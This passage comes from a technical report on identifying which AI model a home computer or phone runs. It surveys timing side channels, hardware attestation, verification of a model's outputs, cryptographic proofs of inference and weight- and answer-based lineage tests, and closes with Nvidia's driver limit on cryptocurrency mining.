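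Timing is more useful to an observer without that control, but only if the system keeps it away from the model files, as with a program in another user's account or in a virtual machine that shares the graphics card. A program running under the owner's account can often open the model folders, so it doesn't need timing. Even where timing is useful, it could at most identify an architecture from a list prepared in advance. A web page would have even less chance. Kim and colleagues concluded that their method isn't practical from JavaScript, the language that web pages run, because browsers don't provide suitable timing.

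### What vendors have closed off

Nvidia limited its performance counters to privileged users after researchers used them to spy on other programs. *Leaky DNN* avoided this limit only by using an older driver without the fix. Intel now obscures its processors' power readings when SGX is on, which makes it harder to study a protected network through those readings. SGX also forbids enclaves from sharing memory with other programs, so methods like DeepRecon's don't work on enclaves.

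Delays are harder to remove because sharing itself causes them. Banerjee and colleagues hid the differences between layers by keeping memory traffic constant and filling the gaps with fake requests. This made their accelerator 14.6% slower on average. Giving every program turns of equal length would hide what Kim and colleagues measured, but a program with little to do would waste part of its turn.

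Kim and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia, which acknowledged them but said that such leaks are difficult to eliminate without a large loss of speed. It advised people with very sensitive work to use the isolation features of its recent server chips, including Multi-Instance GPU. Gu and colleagues found that this feature leaks and told Nvidia in June 2025, but the company gave them no details of a planned fix for the H100 generation.

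## Can a device prove which model it is running?

Instead of searching or monitoring a device, an observer can request evidence of which model it is running. The evidence could be a report signed by the device's own chip, or some of the model's answers, which someone else can check. On a suitable server, a signed report can identify the exact weights file, which the power, radio and timing methods couldn't do. Consumer hardware supports only parts of this, and neither kind of evidence rules out a second model running elsewhere.

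### How a chip signs for its software

Attestation depends on a private key that stays inside a chip. The chip's maker issues a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. In PCs and many servers, a small security processor called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) holds the private key and signs with it. In many recent PCs, the TPM is part of the main processor.

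The chip also needs a record of what the computer has loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by an AI security company and the developer of the Claude models, describes the usual method, called measured boot. Each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it. The firmware hashes the boot loader, the boot loader hashes the core of the operating system, and so on. The hashes go into registers in the TPM that software can't simply overwrite. It can only submit another hash, which the TPM combines with the value already there:

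new value = SHA-256(old value followed by new hash)

The final value depends on every hash and on their order. If someone alters the operating system, its hash changes, and no program that starts later can set the register to the expected value.

To request a report, a verifier sends the machine a new random number, which the TPM signs together with the register values. The number prevents the owner from saving a report made while the machine was running approved software and sending it again later. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the number, then compares the register values with those that approved software would produce. Some versions let a chip sign without revealing which individual chip it is.

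Comparing the registers is manageable for a cloud company that runs thousands of identical machines. Home computers have different firmware, drivers and update histories, and each combination produces different values. The verifier can ask for the list of individual hashes instead, but would have to recognise every item on it.

### Adding the model file

A model file can go into the record in the same way. A loading program hashes the weights before using them and submits the hash to the TPM. Hashing the example copy of Qwen3.5-9B, which is 5.63 gigabytes, takes a modern processor a few seconds. The verifier then looks up the hash in a table of known models.

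A signed hash of the model file is only as reliable as the program that loads the model. If that program hashed one file and loaded another, the signature would still be valid. The record therefore also has to include the loading program and the operating system that started it.

Linux has a built-in system for measuring files, the Integrity Measurement Architecture. When a program opens or runs a file covered by the administrator's rules, Linux hashes the file, adds its name and hash to a list, and updates a TPM register. A verifier can detect removed or changed entries by recomputing the register's value from the list. The standard rules cover programs, software libraries and files opened by the administrator account. A model file opened by an ordinary user would not appear on the list until somebody added a rule for it. The system can also refuse to open files that lack an approved signature,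 which could help an employer limit the models on company laptops.

Developers can also use attestation to keep their weights secret. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE. The developer encrypts the weights before distributing them. To run them, a computer requests a single-use challenge and returns signed reports from its main processor and, if required, its graphics processor. A separate service checks the reports and releases the decryption key only if they meet the developer's conditions. OPAQUE ran this exchange on an H100 graphics processor and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, so passing its 91 checks shows that the logic works but doesn't show that a particular machine is secure.

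This can keep a secret model off unapproved machines. It does nothing for an open-weight model, because anyone can download an unencrypted copy.

### What PCs and phones offer

Windows 11 requires a TPM, so most PCs sold in recent years can sign a report about how they started up, and some online games require this report. It covers the firmware, the boot loader and the parts of Windows that load first, but not files that the user opens later. A PC can therefore show that it started an unmodified copy of Windows, but not that LM Studio then loaded Qwen3.5-9B.

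A TPM also doesn't isolate a running program from the rest of the machine. That takes a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel's SGX, the TEE in the timing study from the previous section, was once available on ordinary laptops, but Intel has dropped it from its newer consumer processors. The TEEs that Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss are for cloud servers.

Phones are better at attesting to apps. An iPhone app can create a key in the Secure Enclave, a separate processor for keys. Apple then certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of that app on a genuine Apple device. Android phones can produce a signed certificate that identifies the app and shows whether the phone started an approved operating system.

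Neither report covers a model that the app downloads after installation. The attestation for IRIS, the Android chat app, would be the same whichever downloaded model it ran. The app's signature does cover weights included in the app itself, but language models are usually too large to include.

An app maker could have the app hash its own model file and sign the result with its attested key. On an unmodified phone, this would be good evidence that the right file was in place, because the operating system stops users from altering the app or reading its memory. The evidence is much weaker if the owner has replaced the operating system. The secure processor can't run the model instead, because it has far too little memory for several gigabytes of weights.

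### Which graphics cards can take part

On a gaming PC the model usually runs on the graphics card, so a report about the main processor does not cover most of the computation. Some data-centre cards solve this with confidential computing, a mode in which the card itself acts as a TEE. The card receives encrypted weights and prompts, decrypts them inside its own memory, and signs a report about itself.

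Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists the hardware for one of the company's designs for protected servers. The graphics processors are the H100, H200, B200 and the server edition of the RTX Pro 6000, and the main processor must be one of a few AMD or Intel server models. The list includes no cards from GeForce, Nvidia's consumer line. Because it covers only that one design, it doesn't prove that every other card lacks confidential computing. But even the DGX Spark, a desktop machine for AI developers whose chip belongs to the same Blackwell generation as the B200, doesn't support it, according to a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum.

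Speed is not much of an obstacle. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 2 models running in protected and unprotected modes. On an H100 GPU, protection reduced tokens per second by 4% to 8%, and by less with larger batches and longer prompts. On a single Intel server processor, the loss was mostly below 10%, but it reached 12% to 24% when the work was split across two.

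Confidential computing would make some of the methods in earlier sections harder to use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the card switches off its debugging and measurement features while the protected model runs, because those features could leak the weights. The kernel counters that identified networks accurately would be unavailable. An observer would have a strong signed statement from the chip but much less independent evidence to check it against.

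### Everything else on the machine

Even if a home computer had such a card, its report wouldn't rule out a second model. The card could return a valid report with an approved runtime, the hash of the example Qwen file and a fresh random number while the owner ran a different model on the main processor, a second graphics card or another computer. The report would be the same, and still accurate. Monfared and colleagues describe the same limit on servers, where attestation tools verify the origin and isolation of a workload but don't reveal how anyone is using the hardware.

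Showing that a device ran no other model is much harder than showing that it ran a particular one. One way is for the attestation report to cover every program that can run, and for the system to refuse all others. Locked phones and games consoles come closest to this, and PCs whose owners can compile and run any program are furthest from it. Linux's list of measured files could help on a company laptop, but only if the measurement rules covered every file. The list would then include thousands of ordinary documents, and the verifier would have to decide whether each unfamiliar hash might belong to a model.

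Nvidia's protected servers require every graphics processor in the machine to be in confidential mode and belong to the same protected virtual machine. If the verifier can confirm this arrangement, it prevents a second graphics processor in the machine from working outside the protected area. The requirement doesn't cover the main processor or a neighboring machine.

Another way is to keep the hardware too busy to do anything else. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) did this on an A100 without any special security features in the card. A trusted program sends the card a random challenge and a function that calculates a checksum of its own code. The function occupies all the card's processing units and as many of their registers as it can. If somebody alters the code, the checksum is either wrong or late. If the checksum is correct and on time, the card and the trusted program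 agree on a secret key, and the card then accepts only commands that carry it.

SAGE can show that a card was running nothing else during the check. But the trusted program needs an SGX enclave, which newer consumer processors don't have. It also needs information about the exact card and its clock speed. The study assumes that an attacker controls the software but not the hardware, whereas someone at their own PC controls both.

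Researchers have also repeatedly broken TEEs, and a signature from a stolen key looks the same as one from the genuine chip.

### Records of use that nobody can rewrite

Attestation could cover what a chip did as well as what it loaded if the chip kept a protected record of its work, but commercial graphics processors don't. Monfared and colleagues add that confidential mode protects some readings but doesn't guarantee a proper account of the work done. Nvidia can't see how buyers use its cards after it sells them.

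O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, list what a chip would need to keep trustworthy records. A secure meter would measure the chip's work, and a counter that can only go up would prevent anyone from lowering the total. The chip would also need protected memory, a clock, and a casing that shows or resists tampering. It could then sign a report of how much computing it had done without revealing the data or the code.

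The proposal came from an August 2024 workshop and mainly concerns large AI developers. The researchers argue that regulating a handful of such companies is easier and more desirable than regulating everyone who owns AI hardware. The one use they mention that involves consumer cards is letting Nvidia check whether customers are connecting large numbers of gaming cards to train AI, which breaches its terms of service.

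They leave important problems unsolved, including how to resist skilled physical attacks and protect the owner's privacy. A chip designed this way would also give Rahman and Tajdari's training detector the trustworthy power readings it needs. The readings wouldn't identify the model, because signing them adds no information about the weights.

### Checking the model's answers

Some tests use the text a model produces. Text depends directly on the weights, so in principle these tests can distinguish a model from a fine-tuned version that has the same layers and draws the same power. A likelihood test runs the claimed model over a reply and looks up the probability the model gives each token. If the reply came from a different model, more of its tokens tend to have low probabilities.

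Models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so many different replies are plausible and a short one isn't much evidence. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, removed most of this freedom by fixing the seed, the number that determines the random choices. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Many runtimes, including vLLM, which is common on servers, then add a random amount to each score and pick the token with the highest total:

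total = score + temperature × random amount

A verifier with the same model, seed and settings, including the temperature, which controls how varied the text is, gets the same random amounts, so it should nearly always pick the same token. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. When they didn't, the test measured the gap between the verifier's highest total and the total for the token in the reply. For example, totals of 14.2 and 14.1 could easily be a rounding difference, but totals of 14.2 and 9 suggest that something else produced the text.

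A test averaged over 300 tokens detected four-bit quantization of the model. Its AUC, a measure of how well it separates two groups, was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. At 20 tokens per second, 300 tokens take 15 seconds to generate. A variant that also uses a compressed sample of the model's internal values needed only two tokens. However, such samples can only show that the text and the values are consistent, not that the model generated the text.

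The verifier also has to decide how large a gap to tolerate, based on results from hardware it trusts. A wider range of hardware makes the limit looser. Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest results for Qwen3-30B-A3B from A100 and H200 chips. The test could still detect large changes, but it had trouble telling a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. Home computers vary much more than these data-centre chips do.

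Four-bit quantization is also a normal and legitimate way to run a model on a home computer. A verifier that compared the example copy of Qwen3.5-9B with the original 16-bit weights would probably flag the copy, so the owner would have to declare which copy the device is running as well as the model's name.

A test by Zhu and colleagues, which Karvonen and colleagues also describe, needs no shared seed, but it typically requires generating 100 replies from a trusted copy of the model for each reply checked. Checking with a shared seed takes much less compute. The verifier already has the whole text and can process it all at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

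### Matching every bit

These tests tolerate small differences because running the same model twice often gives slightly different numbers. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the graphics card, the software and how many requests the card handles together. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that these differences mostly aren't random. Under the same conditions, the results were identical down to the last bit, even on two different A100 cards.

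The owner would have to declare five things:

1. The type of card.
2. The exact weights, in their quantized form.
3. How the work was divided between cards.
4. The versions of the software.
5. The number of requests in each batch.

A verifier can then repeat the calculation and get a pass or fail, without needing the same card. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia data-centre chips on an ordinary processor. For a text of 4,000 tokens, it reproduced all roughly 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared in one attention block of Qwen3-4B.

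The check doesn't have to cover everything. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k records at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. Cankaya estimates that doing this every day for a large model would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many to imitate the rounding. Checking a home computer would take little computing. By the same estimates, one of these processors could check a 6,000-token conversation with a model the size of Qwen3.5-9B in a little over a minute.

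Cankaya didn't test any consumer cards, though one of the chips tested, the L40, belongs to the same generation as the RTX 4090. Quantized models are a bigger problem because some kernels for low-precision integer formats add partial results in whatever order they finish, so their outputs vary from run to run. Cankaya found this variation in some quantized models but not others. Nobody has done the same test on llama.cpp, which matters for most home computers.

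Rounding can also reveal some hidden work. If a server secretly processes another request in the same batch, the last digits of the declared request's results may change. They don't always change, because some batch sizes give the same results, and batch size made no difference when a model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Rounding also wouldn't reveal a different model that ran on the card at a separate time.

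### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a verifier check a model's reply without repeating the calculation. The owner publishes a commitment, a short value calculated from the weights that ties the owner to those weights. After each reply, the owner's computer produces a proof that the committed weights generate that reply from that prompt. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else, so the weights can stay secret.

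Until recently, proving which model produced a reply was too slow to be practical. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would take about 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-weight model. They attribute the estimate to the paper on TOPLOC, another verification method. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a much faster system, FlashProve, on 2 November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times that of running the model. FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion weights, and keeps the weights secret. By default, each proof covers only one token.

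*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for open-weight models that appeared the same month, proved an entire 4,096-token sequence from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a professional graphics card. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. If the ratio were the same on a home computer, proving ten minutes of daily use would take another seven or eight hours a day.

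A false proof has around a one in 10³¹ chance of passing, far lower than the error rate of any statistical test. The proof for the 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, but that matters less when anyone can download the weights.

However, Sable can't prove which model produced an ordinary conversation in llama.cpp, because it needs exact arithmetic. Solberg therefore replaced the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. When both versions chose the most likely next token, they chose the same one 86.3% of the time. On two Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The owner would have to use such a version from the start.

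Generating proofs without a graphics card is still very slow. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports proof times for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on 32 processor threads, about as many as a powerful desktop has. With only 16 tokens of text, the smallest version took 104 seconds and the large version 526 seconds.

A weaker guarantee requires much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals only those along a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. Each check covers only a small part of the calculation, so an error elsewhere could go unnoticed.

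### Somebody has to name the model

Only attestation connects the evidence to a particular chip. Recomputation and cryptographic proofs don't show which computer did the work, because anyone with the weights can produce the text and its proof. For example, a laptop could return a genuine Qwen reply that a server generated.

These methods also start from a claim about which model is running. That suits the customers Anthropic has in mind, who have paid for a particular model and worry that an intermediary has swapped it for a cheaper one. But an owner who wants to hide what a home computer is running has no reason to make such a claim, or to hand over the prompts, replies and seed.

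If a device doesn't claim to run a particular model, an observer could run one of its replies through every known model and see which fits best. This might work for open-weight models, although there are many to test and a short reply might fit several closely related models about equally well. But the observer would first need the private conversation, and anyone who can read it on the computer can usually open the model's folder too.

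## Can a detector follow a model that has been quantized, distilled or run with custom code?

The example copy of Qwen3.5-9B has already been altered, because lmstudio-community rounded its weights to about five bits each. The next owner might train it further on their own documents or switch to a runtime with faster GPU kernels. People usually make such changes to save memory or time, not to hide anything, but each change can remove something a detector relies on.

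### When is an altered copy the same model?

Whether a modified model counts as the same model depends on who is checking. An app maker checking its own installation cares about the exact file, so a re-quantized copy counts as different even if it gives nearly the same answers. A company that suspects a licence violation cares about where the weights came from.

Researchers who test for ancestry mostly use the licence-holder's meaning. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) counts a model as derived from another if further training or quantization of that model produced it, and as unrelated if it was trained independently from scratch. By that rule, the quantized Qwen file and a version fine-tuned to draft contracts both descend from Qwen3.5-9B. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) adds an intermediate category for models of different sizes from one series, such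 as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The rule fits some models badly. A merged model blends the weights of two or more parents, so more than one parent is a correct answer. A model trained from scratch on another model's replies counts as unrelated to that model, even if it learned nearly everything from those replies.

### Quantization

A list of hashes misses quantized copies, but an investigator who has the original weights could repeat the conversion and check whether the result matches byte for byte. *Broken on Arrival* (2026), a study of faulty quantized files, cites work by Liu and Tsai that tests this method on GGUF files from Hugging Face. The method can only work if the investigator uses the same conversion software and settings as the uploader.

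Quantization also reduces the amount of data the processor reads from memory for each token. The MacBook Pro mentioned earlier reads about 380 gigabytes per second, so it would generate about 21 tokens per second with the 16-bit version of Qwen3.5-9B and about 67 with the quantized copy.

An observer who doesn't know the number format can mistake one model for another. Reading a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at five bits per weight takes 10.5 megabytes. An observer who assumed 16-bit weights would conclude that the matrix was about 2,290 numbers wide, which is much closer to the 2,560 of Qwen3.5-4B than to 4,096. Counting multiplications would correct the mistake, because the processor does about as many in any format, but counting layers wouldn't, because both models have 32.

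Power readings have the same weakness, because the number format also has a large effect on the energy each operation uses.

Anwar and colleagues identified networks from kernel profiles, and Xiao and colleagues used an antenna, but neither group tested quantized models. The closest test was of pruning, which shrinks a network by discarding weights. Anwar and colleagues pruned 56 image networks by half and gave the profiles to classifiers trained only on unpruned versions. A random forest and a naive Bayes classifier still identified every network, and a neural network was 81% accurate.

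Results from pruned models are weak evidence about quantized ones. Pruning often just sets weights to zero, in which case the processor runs the same kernels on matrices of the same size, but four-bit weights usually need different kernels.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning normally leaves the layers alone, so architecture detectors should cope with it very well, but only because they can't detect it.

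Anwar and colleagues trained classifiers on networks that sort pictures into 1,000 categories, then tested the classifiers on the same networks with a new final layer for 10 categories. The random forest classifier identified every network. Some of the others did well only with fewer measurements. The neural network classifier, for example, scored 95% with the 25 most informative kernel measurements and 61% with all 450.

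Some fine-tuned models come as an adapter, a small file of changes that the runtime applies to the original weights. The original weights file is unchanged and its hash still matches, so an examiner who checked only that file would wrongly conclude that the device was running the original model.

### A different runtime or different kernels

Switching to another runtime hardly changes a model's answers. The weights also stay the same, although some runtimes need them in another file format, which changes the file's hash. The switch mainly changes how the processor carries out each layer. In one of Xiao and colleagues' recordings, a 12-layer network used Fourier transforms for layers 5 to 8 and matrix multiplication for the rest, so convolutions gave off different radio signals even within one run.

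Both teams measured the effect of software by training on networks in one framework and testing on networks in the other:

| Study and measure | Trained on PyTorch, tested on TensorFlow | Trained on TensorFlow, tested on PyTorch | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues: exact network named, best classifier | 58.2% | 64.1% | 100% |
| Xiao and colleagues: moments labelled with the right layer type | 66.9% | 82.8% | 95.0% on TensorFlow, 97.5% on PyTorch |

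The best classifier's figures overstate what an observer could expect, because the observer couldn't know in advance which classifier would do best on unfamiliar software. The random forest identified every network correctly when the software matched, but only 51.6% and 41.1% across frameworks. It was better at identifying the network's family, getting 91% right when it went from PyTorch to TensorFlow.

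Training on both frameworks solved the problem for those two. Anwar and colleagues expect observers will usually need to do this only once, because they think a new framework is unlikely to rival PyTorch and TensorFlow. That may be true of the image networks they mostly studied, but most of the language-model applications for home computers discussed here already use llama.cpp, which neither team tested.

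Runtimes can also fuse two steps into one kernel, such as an addition and the activation function that follows it. Xiao and colleagues added categories for fused steps to their software and lost little accuracy, apart from occasional mistakes on normalisation layers. But researchers can only add categories for fused steps they know about. The software also had trouble with unusual layer designs missing from its training data.

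### Comparing the weights

When the model file is available, the most direct way to trace an altered model is a lineage test, which compares its weights with those of possible parents. The information that uploaders provide is often no help. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a study which found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

The tool modelDNA compares two models by treating the weights of each as a long list of numbers and calculating the cosine similarity of the lists. The result is 1 for identical lists and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The tool samples blocks of weights at fixed positions, so it compares the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes. It also compares three other features, including how the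 spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, and combines all four into a probability.

For a GGUF file, modelDNA converts the sampled blocks back to ordinary numbers and undoes the row reordering that the conversion software applies to some matrices in Llama-type models. After these steps, a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 with its 16-bit parent and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. The example Qwen file uses the same type of quantization, so the method would probably trace that file to its parent too.

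Identifying a model's parent is easier than working out how the model was modified. Nous-Hermes, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B, had a similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, so rounding had changed Mistral's weights more than this training had changed Llama's. Rounding errors are more or less random, while training pushes many weights in a coordinated direction, so training can affect the answers more even when it changes the weights less. At four bits and below, modelDNA can't reliably distinguish a quantized original from a lightly fine-tuned copy, and it adds a warning to the result.

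Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 altered models from Hugging Face, comparing each with eight possible parents. It picked the right parent every time and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. With so few pairs, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 2.8%. All 13 had the same number of layers as their parents. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had extended a 32-layer model to 48 layers.

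The tool also gave no verdict on a copy in GPTQ, another quantization format, because it doesn't unpack GPTQ's four-bit numbers. It still ranked the true parent first. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports the same obstacle to comparing weights directly. Its method compares the models' internal computations instead, and gave scores close to 1 for every fine-tuned model, while comparing weights directly gave clearly lower scores for some of them. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) leaves GGUF support for its method to future work.

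Software can estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model, because the merged weights are close to a weighted average of the parents' weights. The creator of Monarch-7B published a recipe of 36%, 34% and 30% for its three parents, and modelDNA's estimates were 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. The software needs a list of candidate parents, and its estimates are misleading if that list is incomplete.

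### What a high similarity score means

A similarity score is hard to interpret without scores for unrelated models. In July 2025, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* compared models by how widely the weights in each layer spread around their average. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, the resulting curves for Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen. The analysis came from an anonymous group whose code repository disappeared, and no neutral party could repeat it.

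Chen and colleagues have since shown that this kind of score has trouble telling independently trained models from different-sized models in one series, although it does give high scores to models that share a base. They propose a different number for each matrix of weights W:

t(W) = √(sum of the squares of all the weights in W)

The method calculates t for every layer to produce a curve for each model, then measures the similarity of two models by the correlation between their curves. If the models have different numbers of layers, it stretches the shorter curve to match. On more than 110 pairs of models, it separated independent models, models from one series and models with a shared base more clearly than three earlier methods did. Because t is a sum, rounding each weight should barely change it, and the measure should therefore still work after quantization.

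Neither method shows which of two related models came first. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, solve this by adding a third model from the same family. Suppose two people separately fine-tune the same parent. Their changes usually point in unrelated directions, so from the parent's position the two children lie at roughly a right angle. From one child's position, the parent and the other child lie in more similar directions, at about 45 degrees if both children moved equally far. The model with the wider angle is therefore probably the parent. In symbols, the cosine of the angle is ρ at the parent and

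(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

at the child, where ρ measures how similar the two sets of changes are and λ is how far this child moved compared with the other. The rule gives the wrong answer when ρ is more than half of λ, which can happen if the child barely differs from its parent.

On 176 language models in 16 families, the method correctly identified which model was the parent in 95.3% of parent–child pairs. It was less accurate at distinguishing parent–child pairs from sibling pairs, scoring 82.4% when both kinds of pair count equally. The 160 descendants were fine-tuned models, so the results are weak evidence about quantized ones.

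### Comparing the answers

When an investigator can query a model but can't read its weights, for example because an app stores the model encrypted, a lineage test has to rely on the model's answers. A 2025 test by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena gives two models the same prompts and checks whether they choose the same next token more often than unrelated models do. When Li and colleagues reran it on their 176 models, it recognised 91.25% of the 160 descendants and wrongly linked one of 2,400 unrelated pairs.

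*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reports a much worse result from the same basic comparison, which caught only 19.4% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. Much of the difference probably comes from prompt format. Base models usually receive plain text, while chat models receive it inside a template that marks the user's turn. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model plain text, the figure rose to 81.6%. Someone testing an app may not be able to choose the format.

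Their own method, Stemma, avoids this by using multiple-choice questions that the original model gets wrong. Two unrelated models may both give the correct answer, but they are much less likely to share an unusual mistake. From 3,000 exam questions, Stemma picks 40 on which the original gives the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model rarely makes that mistake.

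Stemma asks 40 multiple-choice questions, each four times with the options in a different order. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct matched the answers of its parent, Qwen2.5-7B, on 39 of them. The unrelated Qwen3-1.7B matched on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options. When the 40 questions were chosen at random instead, the scores were much closer, at 32 and 21. Each reply is at most 16 tokens long, so a home computer generating 20 tokens per second could produce all 160 replies in about two minutes.

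Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs from 56 models. It detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a 1% false-positive rate. In a separate test that varied the system prompt, the reference text supplied with each question and the randomness of the replies, it detected 93.5%. The researchers did not test Stemma against a model trained by someone who knew the questions to answer them differently.

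Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, use ordinary replies instead of exam questions. They calculate how probable each token of a reply is under the suspected parent model and under three unrelated models, and a small neural network turns the pattern into a score. They tested the method on altered copies of six models, including fine-tuned, merged and quantized ones. At a false-positive rate of 3%, it caught every altered copy of Qwen2.5-7B, between 87% and 93% for four other models, and only 54% for Llama-3.1-8B. HuRef, an older test that needs access to the weights, was much more consistent, catching between 89% and 92% for all six.

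Neither set of results shows how well these tests work on quantized models specifically. Yang and colleagues report error rates that combine all the altered copies of each model. Seven of Stemma's 56 models are quantized, all in GPTQ formats, and they account for 14 of the 98 related pairs. Stemma missed 12 related pairs, but that total doesn't show how many involved a quantized model.

A lineage test is meant to link a quantized copy with its original, so working out which of the two is running is a separate problem. *Broken on Arrival* cites a study which found that checks based on a model's output did not reliably detect when someone had substituted a quantized version. The test by Karvonen and colleagues in the previous section did detect four-bit quantization, but it needed the seed and settings used to generate every reply.

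### Distillation

Distillation trains a student network to imitate a teacher network. If the student starts from random weights, none of its weights come from the teacher, and its architecture can be different too. Its file, memory traffic and radio emissions are then those of an unrelated model. Bin Adil and Aamir describe distillation as invisible to every method that compares weights.

Many models with "distill" in their names are existing open-weight models fine-tuned on a teacher's answers. The Stemma tests include one, a version of Mistral-7B trained on answers from a DeepSeek model. Comparing weights should correctly identify it as a descendant of Mistral, but wouldn't reveal anything about the teacher. Zhang and colleagues also count it as a relative of Mistral, so their results suggest that training on a teacher's answers doesn't usually hide a student's original base. They don't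 show whether anyone could find the teacher.

A student model might still pick up its teacher's style, such as favourite phrases, ways of laying out an answer or the order in which it works through a problem. Yang and colleagues' comparison included an older test based on writing style. Its AUC (0.5 is guessing) ranged from 0.418 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.900 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The highest-scoring model is itself a student, a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, so it may have learned an unusually distinctive style. But the test only had to match the student with altered copies of itself. Matching it with its teacher could be much harder, especially if the same teacher had trained several students.

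Style can also mislead, because text written by popular chatbots is common on the web and a model may pick up another's phrases without being distilled from it. Shared mistakes might be better evidence of distillation, because a student trained on a teacher's wrong answers could repeat them. Stemma's questions would be suitable for testing this, but none of the related pairs in its tests is a teacher and its student. Bin Adil and Aamir hope to add behaviour-based methods for detecting distillation to modelDNA, and they plan to label them experimental.

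### Which methods survive which changes

The table covers language models unless it says otherwise. "Untested" means that the studies discussed here did not measure the combination.

| Change to the model | File hash | Kernel profiles and radio signals | Comparing weights | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Fails unless the list includes that exact copy | Untested | Supported for one Q4_K_M GGUF file; four-bit GPTQ is a problem | Quantized copies included in the tests, but with no separate error rate |
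| Fine-tuning | Fails, or wrongly matches if the changes are in an adapter | Supported for image networks with a new final layer; can't tell the copy from the original | Supported: right parent for 13 of 13 models | Supported: 91.25% caught in the largest test |
| Different runtime or kernels | Works if the file is unchanged | Accuracy drops sharply on unfamiliar software; llama.cpp untested | Unaffected, because the test reads the file | Untested for kernels; sensitive to prompt format |
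| Distillation into a new network | Fails | Can only show the student's architecture | Can't find the teacher | Untested for finding the teacher |
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers | Fails | Untested; can't find the teacher | Should find the student's base, but not the teacher | Distilled models included in Stemma's tests for finding the base; untested for finding the teacher |

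## Has a consumer device ever been built to recognise a kind of workload?

In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card whose driver recognised one kind of cryptocurrency mining and slowed it down. Researchers have since built detectors for mining that criminals hide on other people's computers, and many online games now require proof of how a PC started up. Nvidia's limit and the games' checks had to work in people's homes, against owners with a reason to get round them, which is a harder test than most laboratory studies provide.

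### Nvidia's mining limit

Many cryptocurrencies rely on mining, in which computers compete to solve a puzzle and the winner earns new coins. The only way to solve the puzzle is to try one number after another, so a miner's earnings depend on the hash rate, the number of attempts per second. Graphics cards were good at the puzzle used by Ethereum, one of the largest cryptocurrencies, so miners were buying cards that Nvidia wanted gamers to have.

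Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale that Nvidia's driver for the card would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50%. Nvidia also introduced a separate line of cards for miners, which had no display outputs and so were no use to gamers.

Ethereum's algorithm was a good target because it is so repetitive. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes each attempt as two rounds of hashing and 64 lookups at random places in a large table in the card's memory. A mining card repeats this for as long as it is switched on. Wuebbling didn't say which attributes the driver checked, or how often it mistook other work for mining.

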